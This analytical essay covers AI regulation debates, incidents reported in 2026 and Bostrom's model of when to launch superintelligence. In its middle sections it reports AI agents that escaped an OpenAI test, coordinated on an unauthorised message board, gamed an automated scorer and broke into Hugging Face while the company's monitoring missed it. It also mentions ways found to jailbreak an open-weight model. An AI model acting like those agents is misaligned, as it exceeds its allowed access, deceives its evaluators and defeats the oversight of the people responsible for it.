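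Ball's conditions are stricter than the argument for urgency requires. A government can pay close attention and still act too late, and legislators may miss even steady progress if it happens inside a company. The risk also isn't negligible just because each of the three beliefs is doubtful. If each has a 50% chance of being true and they are independent, there is a 12.5% chance that all three are true. They are probably not independent, since a sudden leap would give companies and governments less time to respond.

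### Whether abilities leapt

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In one company test, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, compared with two successes in several hundred attempts for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. This increase looks very much like the leap Ball described.

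The change looks more gradual in another test. The UK's AI Security Institute had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22. But Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

Steady improvement can produce both results, because a long attack fails if any step fails. If a model has an independent 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the attack about 38% of the time. Evaluators who count completed steps could anticipate this jump, which would seem sudden to people who watch only for completed attacks.

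Ball's wording also requires models to start with almost no ability to do harm, but they did not. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. That report was a public warning five months before Mythos Preview, but SB 53 took more than twice that long to go from first proposal to its first duty taking effect.

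Ball was therefore right to take the leap seriously, but we don't know how much damage Mythos Preview could have done, because Anthropic never offered it to everyone. Its skill at finding security flaws also helps defenders, and staff at the National Security Agency were reportedly impressed by how quickly it searched for them (Transformer, *Government control of AI has begun*). Its record in cybersecurity is also weak evidence of whether AI will make biological weapons much easier to build, a risk Ball thought somewhat overrated because much of the work is physical.

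### Whether developers kept control

In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test at OpenAI. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not notice for a week, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

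OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), found that the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They had already found a way to cheat on the cybersecurity test they were taking. Most joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept their cheating.

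Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The incident is strong evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developer never intended, but much weaker evidence that they want power or mean people harm. The agreement with OpenAI excluded OpenAI's safeguards from the investigation, so the finding that its monitoring failed rests mainly on the company's own report, though a company has little reason to invent such a failure.

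Ball was wrong to expect closed companies to keep good control of their models. He was thinking of misuse by customers, which a company can spot and stop. In this incident, OpenAI's own agents caused the trouble, during a test that lacked the safeguards on its public products. Anthropic has also reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Meta has disclosed an incident, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. METR has documented dozens more cases of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

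A law that applied only at release would have missed these failures. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues for legal safeguards on development, because the models had gone wrong before any outsider had access to them. SB 1047 would at least have applied at that stage, since its duties began before training. It is doubtful that it would have prevented the breach, because the power to shut a model down is little use to a company that doesn't know anything is wrong.

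Ball's record on open-weight models is mixed. He was right that the most capable models would remain closed, but open-weight models are only months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and the best American one trails by about six. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

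These gaps matter because a closed model's capabilities are useful as a warning only until an open-weight model matches them. A gap of three to seven months is at or below the low end of the 6 to 18 months that Ball allowed for governments to respond. Ball also relied on Meta and Mistral being cautious, but the leading open-weight developers are now Chinese. Transformer reports that the research group FAR.AI found three ways to make DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, comply with nearly all harmful requests.

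The open-weight models released so far don't show whether a developer would knowingly release one that could cause a catastrophe. The strength of Chinese developers also supports one of Ball's objections to SB 1047, since California would struggle to enforce its law in China.

### Whether governments stayed indifferent

Ball was most clearly right about indifference. Within a month of the Mythos announcement, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to the model. No law gave the White House the power to block it, as Transformer points out, so Anthropic could in theory have refused.

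On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the order's main provisions. National security agencies would build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Developers could then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and help select the "trusted partners" who would get it early. According to The Blaze (2026), the official fact sheet stated that the order did not create mandatory licensing.

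The government soon went beyond what the order described. *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable, a commercial version of Mythos with strict safeguards. A few days later, officials learned of a way around some of the safeguards and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. Anthropic did not, so the government used export controls to bar everyone except US persons from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check which users were US persons, so it had to withdraw both models worldwide. Ball stresses that much about the episode is unclear, including how serious the flaw was.

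Later that month OpenAI reportedly limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Ball argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that a model earns most of its money in the few months before competitors match it, which makes such delays expensive.

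In 2024 Ball argued that there was no need to worry about federal indifference, because the government tends to "lash out aggressively" when threatened. Two years later he protested that it had gone within weeks from extreme laxity to a system that experts found "incomprehensibly strict". He had predicted the government's speed well, but waiting had not produced the careful, evidence-based law he had hoped for. Transformer blames the improvisation on legislators who ignored years of warnings and left officials with no rules to apply. That is a good reason to prepare rules before a crisis, but it does not show that SB 1047 would have prevented this one. California's SB 53 was already in force and did not stop federal officials from improvising.

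The government's later steps were milder. In early August it agreed a voluntary framework with the leading companies for reviewing frontier models. The details remained private, to the annoyance of smaller developers, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to four layers of checks:

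- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Its signatories and promoters also disagreed about how much it achieved. Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

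Voluntary arrangements leave the main problem unsolved for those who want the state to be able to stop a dangerous release. When Trump signed the June order, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told CGTN (2026) that the government needed the power to block such releases. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, pointed out that no federal law governed how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems. The accord mentions future legislation only as a possibility.

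Governments also cannot respond to what they don't know about. The policy analyst Dave Kasten, whom Hashim quotes in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, said Anthropic was using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government learned of it. The June order lets the government see models before release, but Kasten thought the bigger question was what it can see of their internal use.

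The European Union already had a binding law but has moved more slowly. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents. The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would be five or six months after the Hugging Face breach. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

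Any case under the AI Act faces legal doubts. The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers question whether the Act applies. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the definition of a "serious incident" was written for finished AI systems and that legislators never adapted it when they added the rules for models. The breach also took place about three weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

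The gaps in the Act support Ball's warning that rules written before a danger is clear can fail to cover it. But the Act gave the Commission an established way to question the companies, and the White House had nothing comparable when it intervened over Mythos.

### How Ball's own position changed

Ball had begun to support some rules before these events. After the veto, he told Lawfare that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general". In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for regulating large developers rather than individual models. Ball also supported SB 53, after being impressed by "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, presents this as pragmatism.

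Ball prefers to wait even though he thinks superintelligence may come soon. He told 80,000 Hours that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was above 80%, and that general superintelligence might take only five to ten years. But he thought an AI was unlikely to turn against humanity, because one that wanted power would do better by creating economic value than by using force. He worried more that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that an early mistake can commit a country to the wrong tools and institutions.

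By June 2026 Ball had joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has a financial interest in the rules he discusses. That month he proposed replacing the improvised federal system with independent auditors. According to a summary by SmarterX, the government would certify the auditors, who would check each company against its own published safety framework. The plan is consistent with his 2024 essay, which left room for regulation once the evidence arrived. It also revives part of SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits.

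### Slow adoption as a reason to wait

A separate case for waiting holds even if AI improves quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes could kill people. Electric motors did little for factories until owners had redesigned their buildings and working practices around them, which took decades.

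Narayanan and Kapoor use a survey of American adults to show that headline figures can mislead. About 40% had used generative AI, but it assisted only between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. They argue that if deep adoption takes decades, society will have time to notice and correct problems, even if laboratories advance much faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to limits on who may build or obtain powerful models. One reason is that harmful requests to a model often look the same as harmless ones. The same persuasive email could be marketing or part of a fraud, so email filters and alert recipients may be better defences than restrictions on the model. Limits are also hard to maintain as training gets cheaper, and they concentrate power in a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund research on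 risks, collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers.

Critics objected that hundreds of millions of people had taken up ChatGPT within a few years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that user counts hide how little many people use AI's newer abilities. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also explained that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable.

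Two months later, they and members of the AI Futures Project published a list of their shared views in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides accepted that AI able to do virtually everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that developers should be more transparent and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether such AI is coming soon, and slow adoption of today's products cannot settle that question.

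The Hugging Face breach shows a gap in the argument from slow adoption. The breach happened during a developer's own tests, so the caution of hospitals and banks offered no protection. AI companies can also adopt their own models long before anyone else does, and METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before suggests that this early adoption already matters. Slow adoption also offers little protection against cyberattacks, since one capable attacker may be enough.

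Other parts of the same episode support Narayanan and Kapoor. Hugging Face disclosed the breach three days before OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert, which shows the value of defences outside the company that built the model. OpenAI's remedies were familiar security measures, such as isolating models from the internet and watching them more closely. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview combined resilience with restriction, because defenders had time to repair flaws only as long as others had to wait for access.

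Hugging Face could investigate the breach, repair its systems and warn others. Resilience works well for harms like that, but it depends on society surviving the first failure well enough to learn from it.

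## How the estimated risk sets the delay worth accepting

Delaying powerful AI gives researchers time to make it safer but also postpones the good that AI could do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates how much delay is worth accepting. The acceptable delay depends mainly on p(doom) and on how fast safety research can lower it.

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and gives no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent from being born. Philosophers call this standpoint person-affecting. Bostrom does not say it is the right one, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

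### Launching now or never

Suppose that, without superintelligence, people alive today would live another 40 years on average. Suppose also that a safe superintelligence would improve medicine so much that everyone's yearly risk of death fell to about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The average person could then expect to live another 1,400 years.

If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, a person's expected remaining life after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

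The general form uses yearly death rates. A constant death rate *m* gives a life expectancy of 1/*m*, so the rate without superintelligence, *m*0, is 1/40, and the rate after a successful launch, *m*1, is 1/1,400. Let *q*0 and *q*1 stand for the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching gives *q*0/*m*0 quality-adjusted years, while launching now gives (1 − *x*) × *q*1/*m*1. Launching is better if

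*x* < 1 − (*q*0 × *m*1) / (*q*1 × *m*0).

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The percentages are the highest risks at which launching still raises quality-adjusted life expectancy. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching would break even at a one-in-three risk of killing everyone. Bostrom therefore compares a launch to dangerous surgery for a fatal illness. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

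### Choosing when to launch

Developers can delay a launch without giving it up altogether. Similarly, a patient can put off an operation until surgeons get better at it, at the risk of dying in the meantime.

Let *p* be the probability that a launch kills everyone, and suppose that safety research reduces it at a constant proportional rate *k*. A risk that starts at *p*0 is then *p*0 × e^(−*kt*) after *t* years. Waiting slightly longer changes a person's expected life in three ways, each measured in years of life per year of waiting:

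- The launch becomes safer, which adds *kp*/*m*1.
- The person lives through the wait itself, which adds 1.
- The person may die before the launch and miss its benefits, which subtracts *m*0(1 − *p*)/*m*1.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the loss. They are equal when *kp* + *m*1 = *m*0(1 − *p*), so the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*0 − *m*1) / (*m*0 + *k*).

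Appendix A of the paper derives the same threshold by finding the launch date *t* that maximises total expected life. Total expected life is (1 − e^(−*m*0*t*))/*m*0 + e^(−*m*0*t*) × (1 − *p*0e^(−*kt*))/*m*1.

With *k* = 0.1 a year, the threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. The gains and losses on either side of it look like this:

| Current risk of a launch | Years of life gained per year of waiting | Years of life lost per year of waiting | Better choice |
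|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | 17.5 | Wait |
| 19.4% | 28 | 28 | Either |
| 5% | 8 | 33 | Launch |

A risk that starts at 50% takes ln(0.50/0.194)/0.1, or about 9.5 years, to fall to the 19.4% threshold. A risk that starts at 5% is already below the threshold, so no delay is worthwhile. Bostrom gives 9.4 years for the 50% case. By "10% a year" he means that a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.105.

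The speed of safety progress matters as much as the starting risk:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 5% | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% | Delay from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 15.5 years |
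| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. A reader who rebuilt the model found that this should be about 31.4, and the formula agrees.)

A long delay is unnecessary if safety research progresses very fast, and useless to most people now alive if it progresses very slowly. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and thinks safety research will barely reduce it should therefore want to launch sooner than someone who sees the same risk but has more faith in the research. But under Bostrom's formula, it is best never to launch if the risk is 99% and safety makes no progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard disaster as almost certain, also call for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

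The row with no progress has a threshold of 97%, the same as for the choice between launching now and never launching. The 97% threshold therefore applies only if waiting does not reduce the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the highest risk worth accepting is about 19%.

Nobody has measured *k*, and there is little reason to expect it to be constant. The risk also depends on which system the developer launches. If systems became more dangerous at least as quickly as safety research improved, *p* could stay the same or rise.

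### Impatience, better lives and dislike of gambling

The basic model values a year of life in the year 3000 as highly as next year. Bostrom also tries a 3% discount rate, which makes each year count for about 3% less than the one before. This greatly reduces the value of a 1,400-year life, so if safety never improves, the highest risk worth accepting falls from 97% to 44%.

A better life after the launch has the opposite effect, because each year of delay is then a year spent in worse conditions. But with the 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, the threshold cannot rise above 34%, however good life becomes. A person has to survive the launch to enjoy that life, so under these assumptions a risk of 50% always justifies some delay.

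Bostrom also accounts for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, although it would leave their expected lifespan unchanged. He therefore makes each additional year worth less than the one before, to a degree that fits surveys in health economics.

| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
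|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Also with life twice as good after launch | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
| Also with extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The recommended delay is fairly stable for someone who expects steady progress in safety, ranging from about 7 to 11 years (middle column). If they expect slow progress, it ranges from nothing to 29 years (last column), depending on assumptions about preferences that have little to do with AI.

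An average also hides conflicts between people. In the basic model with *k* = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, someone with ten years left to live should accept a delay of less than a month, while someone with 60 years left should want one of about 13 years. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a government that gave extra weight to the worst-off would wait less.

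### When a pause would help most

Developers cannot launch a superintelligence today, so Bostrom's fuller model separates the time until AGI becomes available from any deliberate pause before its release. He expects safety research to be most productive at the start of the pause, when researchers can first examine the system itself and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The first 16 months of a pause would therefore cut the risk by almost half.

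This model connects the delay to timelines. The table assumes that safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year until AGI is available. The starting risk is the probability that launching AGI today, if that were possible, would cause extinction.

| Time until AGI is available | Best pause if the risk starts at 20% | Best pause if it starts at 50% | Best pause if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
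| Available now | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 10 years | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Short timelines favour a longer pause, because less safety research will have happened before AGI arrives. Many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points where Bostrom assumes progress slows down. The advice to pause briefly comes largely from those assumptions, which he chose as plausible illustrations and did not estimate from data.

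If society could also speed up the arrival of AGI, doing so is often the best choice in the model. Bostrom summarises the general advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With AGI five years away and a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to build it as soon as possible and then pause for 16 months. At a starting risk of 80%, there is no reason to hurry.

This advice works only if developers can safely hold a finished system while they study it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which suggests a pause before release would also carry risks. Bostrom partly allows for this by considering a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is available. If the ordinary death rate doubled at that point, the three-year pause in the table would shrink to 1.3 years.

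Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by coming too early or by driving the work to less careful developers. The calculations describe an ideal delay that somebody can start and stop at will, and he says they do not support any particular policy by themselves.

### The objections

The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew a long and often hostile discussion, and Bostrom took part. The harshest critic, a user called habryka, called it "sociopathic" to be indifferent to everyone not yet born. Habryka added that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

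Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complicated ethics. He compared it to a caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where different moral theories are represented and none rules alone. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. Habryka accepted this but answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He argued that most politicians would surely call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until death.

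That answer persuasively describes what most people want, but another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which respondents did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way.

Jan Kulveit made the related objection that a count of healthy years leaves out things people now alive want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Kulveit also argued that the surgery comparison has a planner decide for the patient without the patient's consent. Bostrom answered that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from an analysis of the options. He added that the processes for deciding when to launch AI will probably not be fully legitimate anyway, so it is useful to know which way various people should try to push them.

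The reply defends doing the calculation but does not solve the problem of consent. A patient who refuses surgery avoids its risks, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Kulveit also predicted that people would cite the paper loosely to support going faster, despite its disclaimers, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

Several readers doubted that the 97% threshold means anything. One pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows p(doom) to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under that definition, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would raise life expectancy just as much in the simple model. Bostrom replied that he meant the model to identify when life expectancy rises, not to show that such a risk is "acceptable". He also thought deliberately killing people might be morally different from letting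 a technology develop, even if the numbers were the same.

The example shows that a higher average is not enough to justify a policy, but it leaves the more useful timing results mostly unaffected. The complaint that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary doesn't change them much either. Bostrom admitted that he picked the figure mainly to illustrate the point, but with *k* = 0.1, replacing it with a million years raises the threshold only from 19.4% to 20%.

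Other critics questioned the list of possible outcomes. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. The rich might also keep the new medicine for themselves. Either possibility would lower the risk worth accepting. But Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

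Ordinary medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, and one reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely this is. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait, but said it had been slow so far. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI became available, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.1, assuming AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 50%.

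### Counting future generations

Bostrom had defended the opposite priority more than two decades earlier. *Astronomical waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argued that for every year of delay in colonising the universe, an enormous number of happy lives are never lived. He still concluded that utilitarians, who seek the greatest total well-being, should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose only a hundred-millionth of it, whereas extinction would lose it all.

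Waiting is still dangerous on this view, because humanity might die out for another reason before it launches a safe superintelligence. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the two dangers. Let *h* be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and suppose that a successful launch would end it. Humanity's chance of surviving both dangers is then e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*)), which is highest if the launch happens when the launch risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *k*). This is Bostrom's threshold with the yearly extinction rate in place of the yearly death rate, and with no deaths after the launch.

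Binder's example has the risk of a launch falling by 10% a year and a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year. The threshold is then about 1%, compared with 19% when only living people count. With *k* = 0.1, the delays change as follows:

| Starting risk | Delay if only living people count | Delay if only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 3 months | 30 years |
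| 50% | 9.5 years | 39 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 44 years |

Most of the deaths during a 39-year delay get no weight in the last column, because they would not end humanity. The result also depends heavily on the background risk. If wars and engineered diseases created a 1% chance of extinction each year, the threshold would rise to 9%. A starting risk of 50% would then justify 17 years of delay, and a starting risk of 5% would justify none.

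The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the idea that reducing such risks should outweigh nearly everything else. According to Harris's *Summary* of the argument, Thorstad finds that the case for reducing extinction risk is weaker when the risk is high. If humanity faces grave danger every century, surviving one danger secures only a fairly short future. The objection has less force if a safe superintelligence would protect humanity from later dangers, as in Binder's model.

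A person can give weight to both columns, and even a modest concern for future people can justify waiting years instead of months. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to protect future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. The average person's life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the chance of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. The reader calculated the longest delay these people would accept, which is not necessarily the best one.

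### Why people with the same timeline can want opposite policies

The formula for the threshold does not include a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose two people both expect developers to have one ready in 2028, and agree that launching it would have a 5% chance of killing everyone and that research could reduce this risk by about a tenth each year. They can still correctly reach different conclusions from their values. If one cares only about people now alive, that person wants no delay, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival wants 16 years, on Binder's assumptions.

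People with the same values can disagree just as sharply. Take the 2023 survey's median of 5% and Geoffrey Irving's 50% as the risk of an immediate launch. Bostrom's basic model with *k* = 0.1 then recommends no delay for the first and 9.5 years for the second. It would recommend no delay at a 10% risk either, although many people would consider that risk intolerable. (Published estimates of p(doom) usually include the chance that powerful AI never arrives, so the risk at launch could be higher.)

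Evidence can narrow some of these disagreements. Bostrom models a series of safety tests that dangerous systems tend to fail and safe ones tend to pass, with the results guiding the decision to launch. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and reduces the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. Testing increases the expected benefit in both scenarios.

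People who want to launch soon and those who want to wait therefore both have reason to support mandatory testing, provided that developers and governments act on the results. But they might still disagree about whether a system with a measured risk of 5% was ready to launch, because no test can settle how much the unborn should count.

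## How early rules can backfire

Real rules come out of politics, unlike the ideal delay in Bostrom's calculations, and a badly made one could raise the risk it was meant to reduce. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tells four short fictional stories of how this might happen. The author expects more than one of these patterns, but not all of them, if heavy regulation passes. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that governments have poor incentives to deal with catastrophic risk. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argues specifically against a pause.

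### Aiming at the wrong danger

Legislators tend to write rules about dangers they already understand. If a company cannot launch a model until it complies, its safety staff will work on those dangers first and may never reach the others. In the first LessWrong story, a researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. Her manager tells her to work only on the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos or piercings, because a federal agency won't approve it until she fixes that. Congress wrote the agency's rules before anyone had invented the technique that worries her.

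The post compares this with institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. It adds that nearly every AI safety theorist has a different theory, so legislators have no agreed list of dangers to copy.

Tabarrok sees an early sign of the problem in a May 2023 Senate hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for local news outlets and the country singer Garth Brooks.

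SB 53 and the RAISE Act are better targeted because both deal directly with catastrophic risk. But a rule can address the right danger and still apply at the wrong time. For example, a law that applied only at release would have missed the Hugging Face breach. If poorly targeted or poorly timed rules were common, safety staff would report spending most of their time on faults they considered minor, and serious incidents would keep falling outside the law.

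Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that badly designed rules usually slow AI development unintentionally, which she thinks does little harm. That is true only if the rule doesn't slow safety research too much. Suppose a launch is five years away, its risk is now 20%, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, to about 12% at launch. If a misdirected rule postpones the launch by a year but halves the speed of safety research, the risk at launch is about 15%. The delay lowers the risk only if safety research slows by less than about a sixth.

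### Thresholds that go out of date

Several laws identify frontier models by the computing power used in training, which a developer can count before anyone knows what the model can do. But a given ability needs less computing each year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated, with wide uncertainty, that in computer vision the computing required halves about every nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with 10^25 in two and a half years.

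If the price of computing also halves over the same period, in line with the trend Belrose cites, the cost of training that model falls by 95%. Developers could then match a $100 million model, about the cheapest that SB 1047 would have covered, for about $5 million and stay outside the law. However, the bill would have let a state agency revise the computing threshold from 2027.

In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. By the usual method of estimation, training its base model took about 3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the 10^25 threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

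Companies can also design around a definition. Belrose predicted that developers would get around a limit based on the size of GPT-4 by building models that use fewer parameters more efficiently. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will present a dangerous new model as a slightly improved old one to avoid the cost of certifying it again. The post cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a precedent. Boeing certified it as a version of a 1960s design, and US regulators let existing 737 pilots fly it without simulator training. Faulty activation of a new flight-control system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

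A threshold that misses a dangerous model usually leaves the public no worse off than it would be with no rule, unless people relax because they think the law protects them. Newsom raised that worry about SB 1047. The remedy is to keep the threshold current. The European Commission can change its threshold and extend its rules to models that fall below it. The clearest evidence that a threshold is outdated would be a dangerous ability appearing first in a model the law did not cover.

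### Rules that favour large companies

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies come to control their regulator's rules. Few organisations besides the leading developers know enough to advise on the details of an AI law, so those developers can steer it towards what they already do. They can also afford lawyers and compliance staff that smaller rivals cannot. The law then strengthens the leading developers, who will have the most influence over its next revision.

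Two of the stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* follow this pattern. In one, a small group cannot get permission to use enough computing for a harmless study of how models work inside. Large developers and arms manufacturers get permission easily, because the agency designed its forms around requests like theirs. In the other, a licensing law ends useful open-source models, so everyone has to buy AI from a few companies, whose profits double.

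The post and Tabarrok both cite the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Oil and gas projects have exemptions that many similar renewable energy projects lack. As a result, a law that environmentalists fought for now obstructs the replacement of fossil fuels.

The evidence from AI is mixed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, so they probably didn't expect it to shut out their rivals. The voluntary framework of August 2026 fits the theory better, because the leading companies agreed on it with the government and the details stayed private. In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan accuses a handful of companies of using fear of AI to lock everyone else out of the technology.

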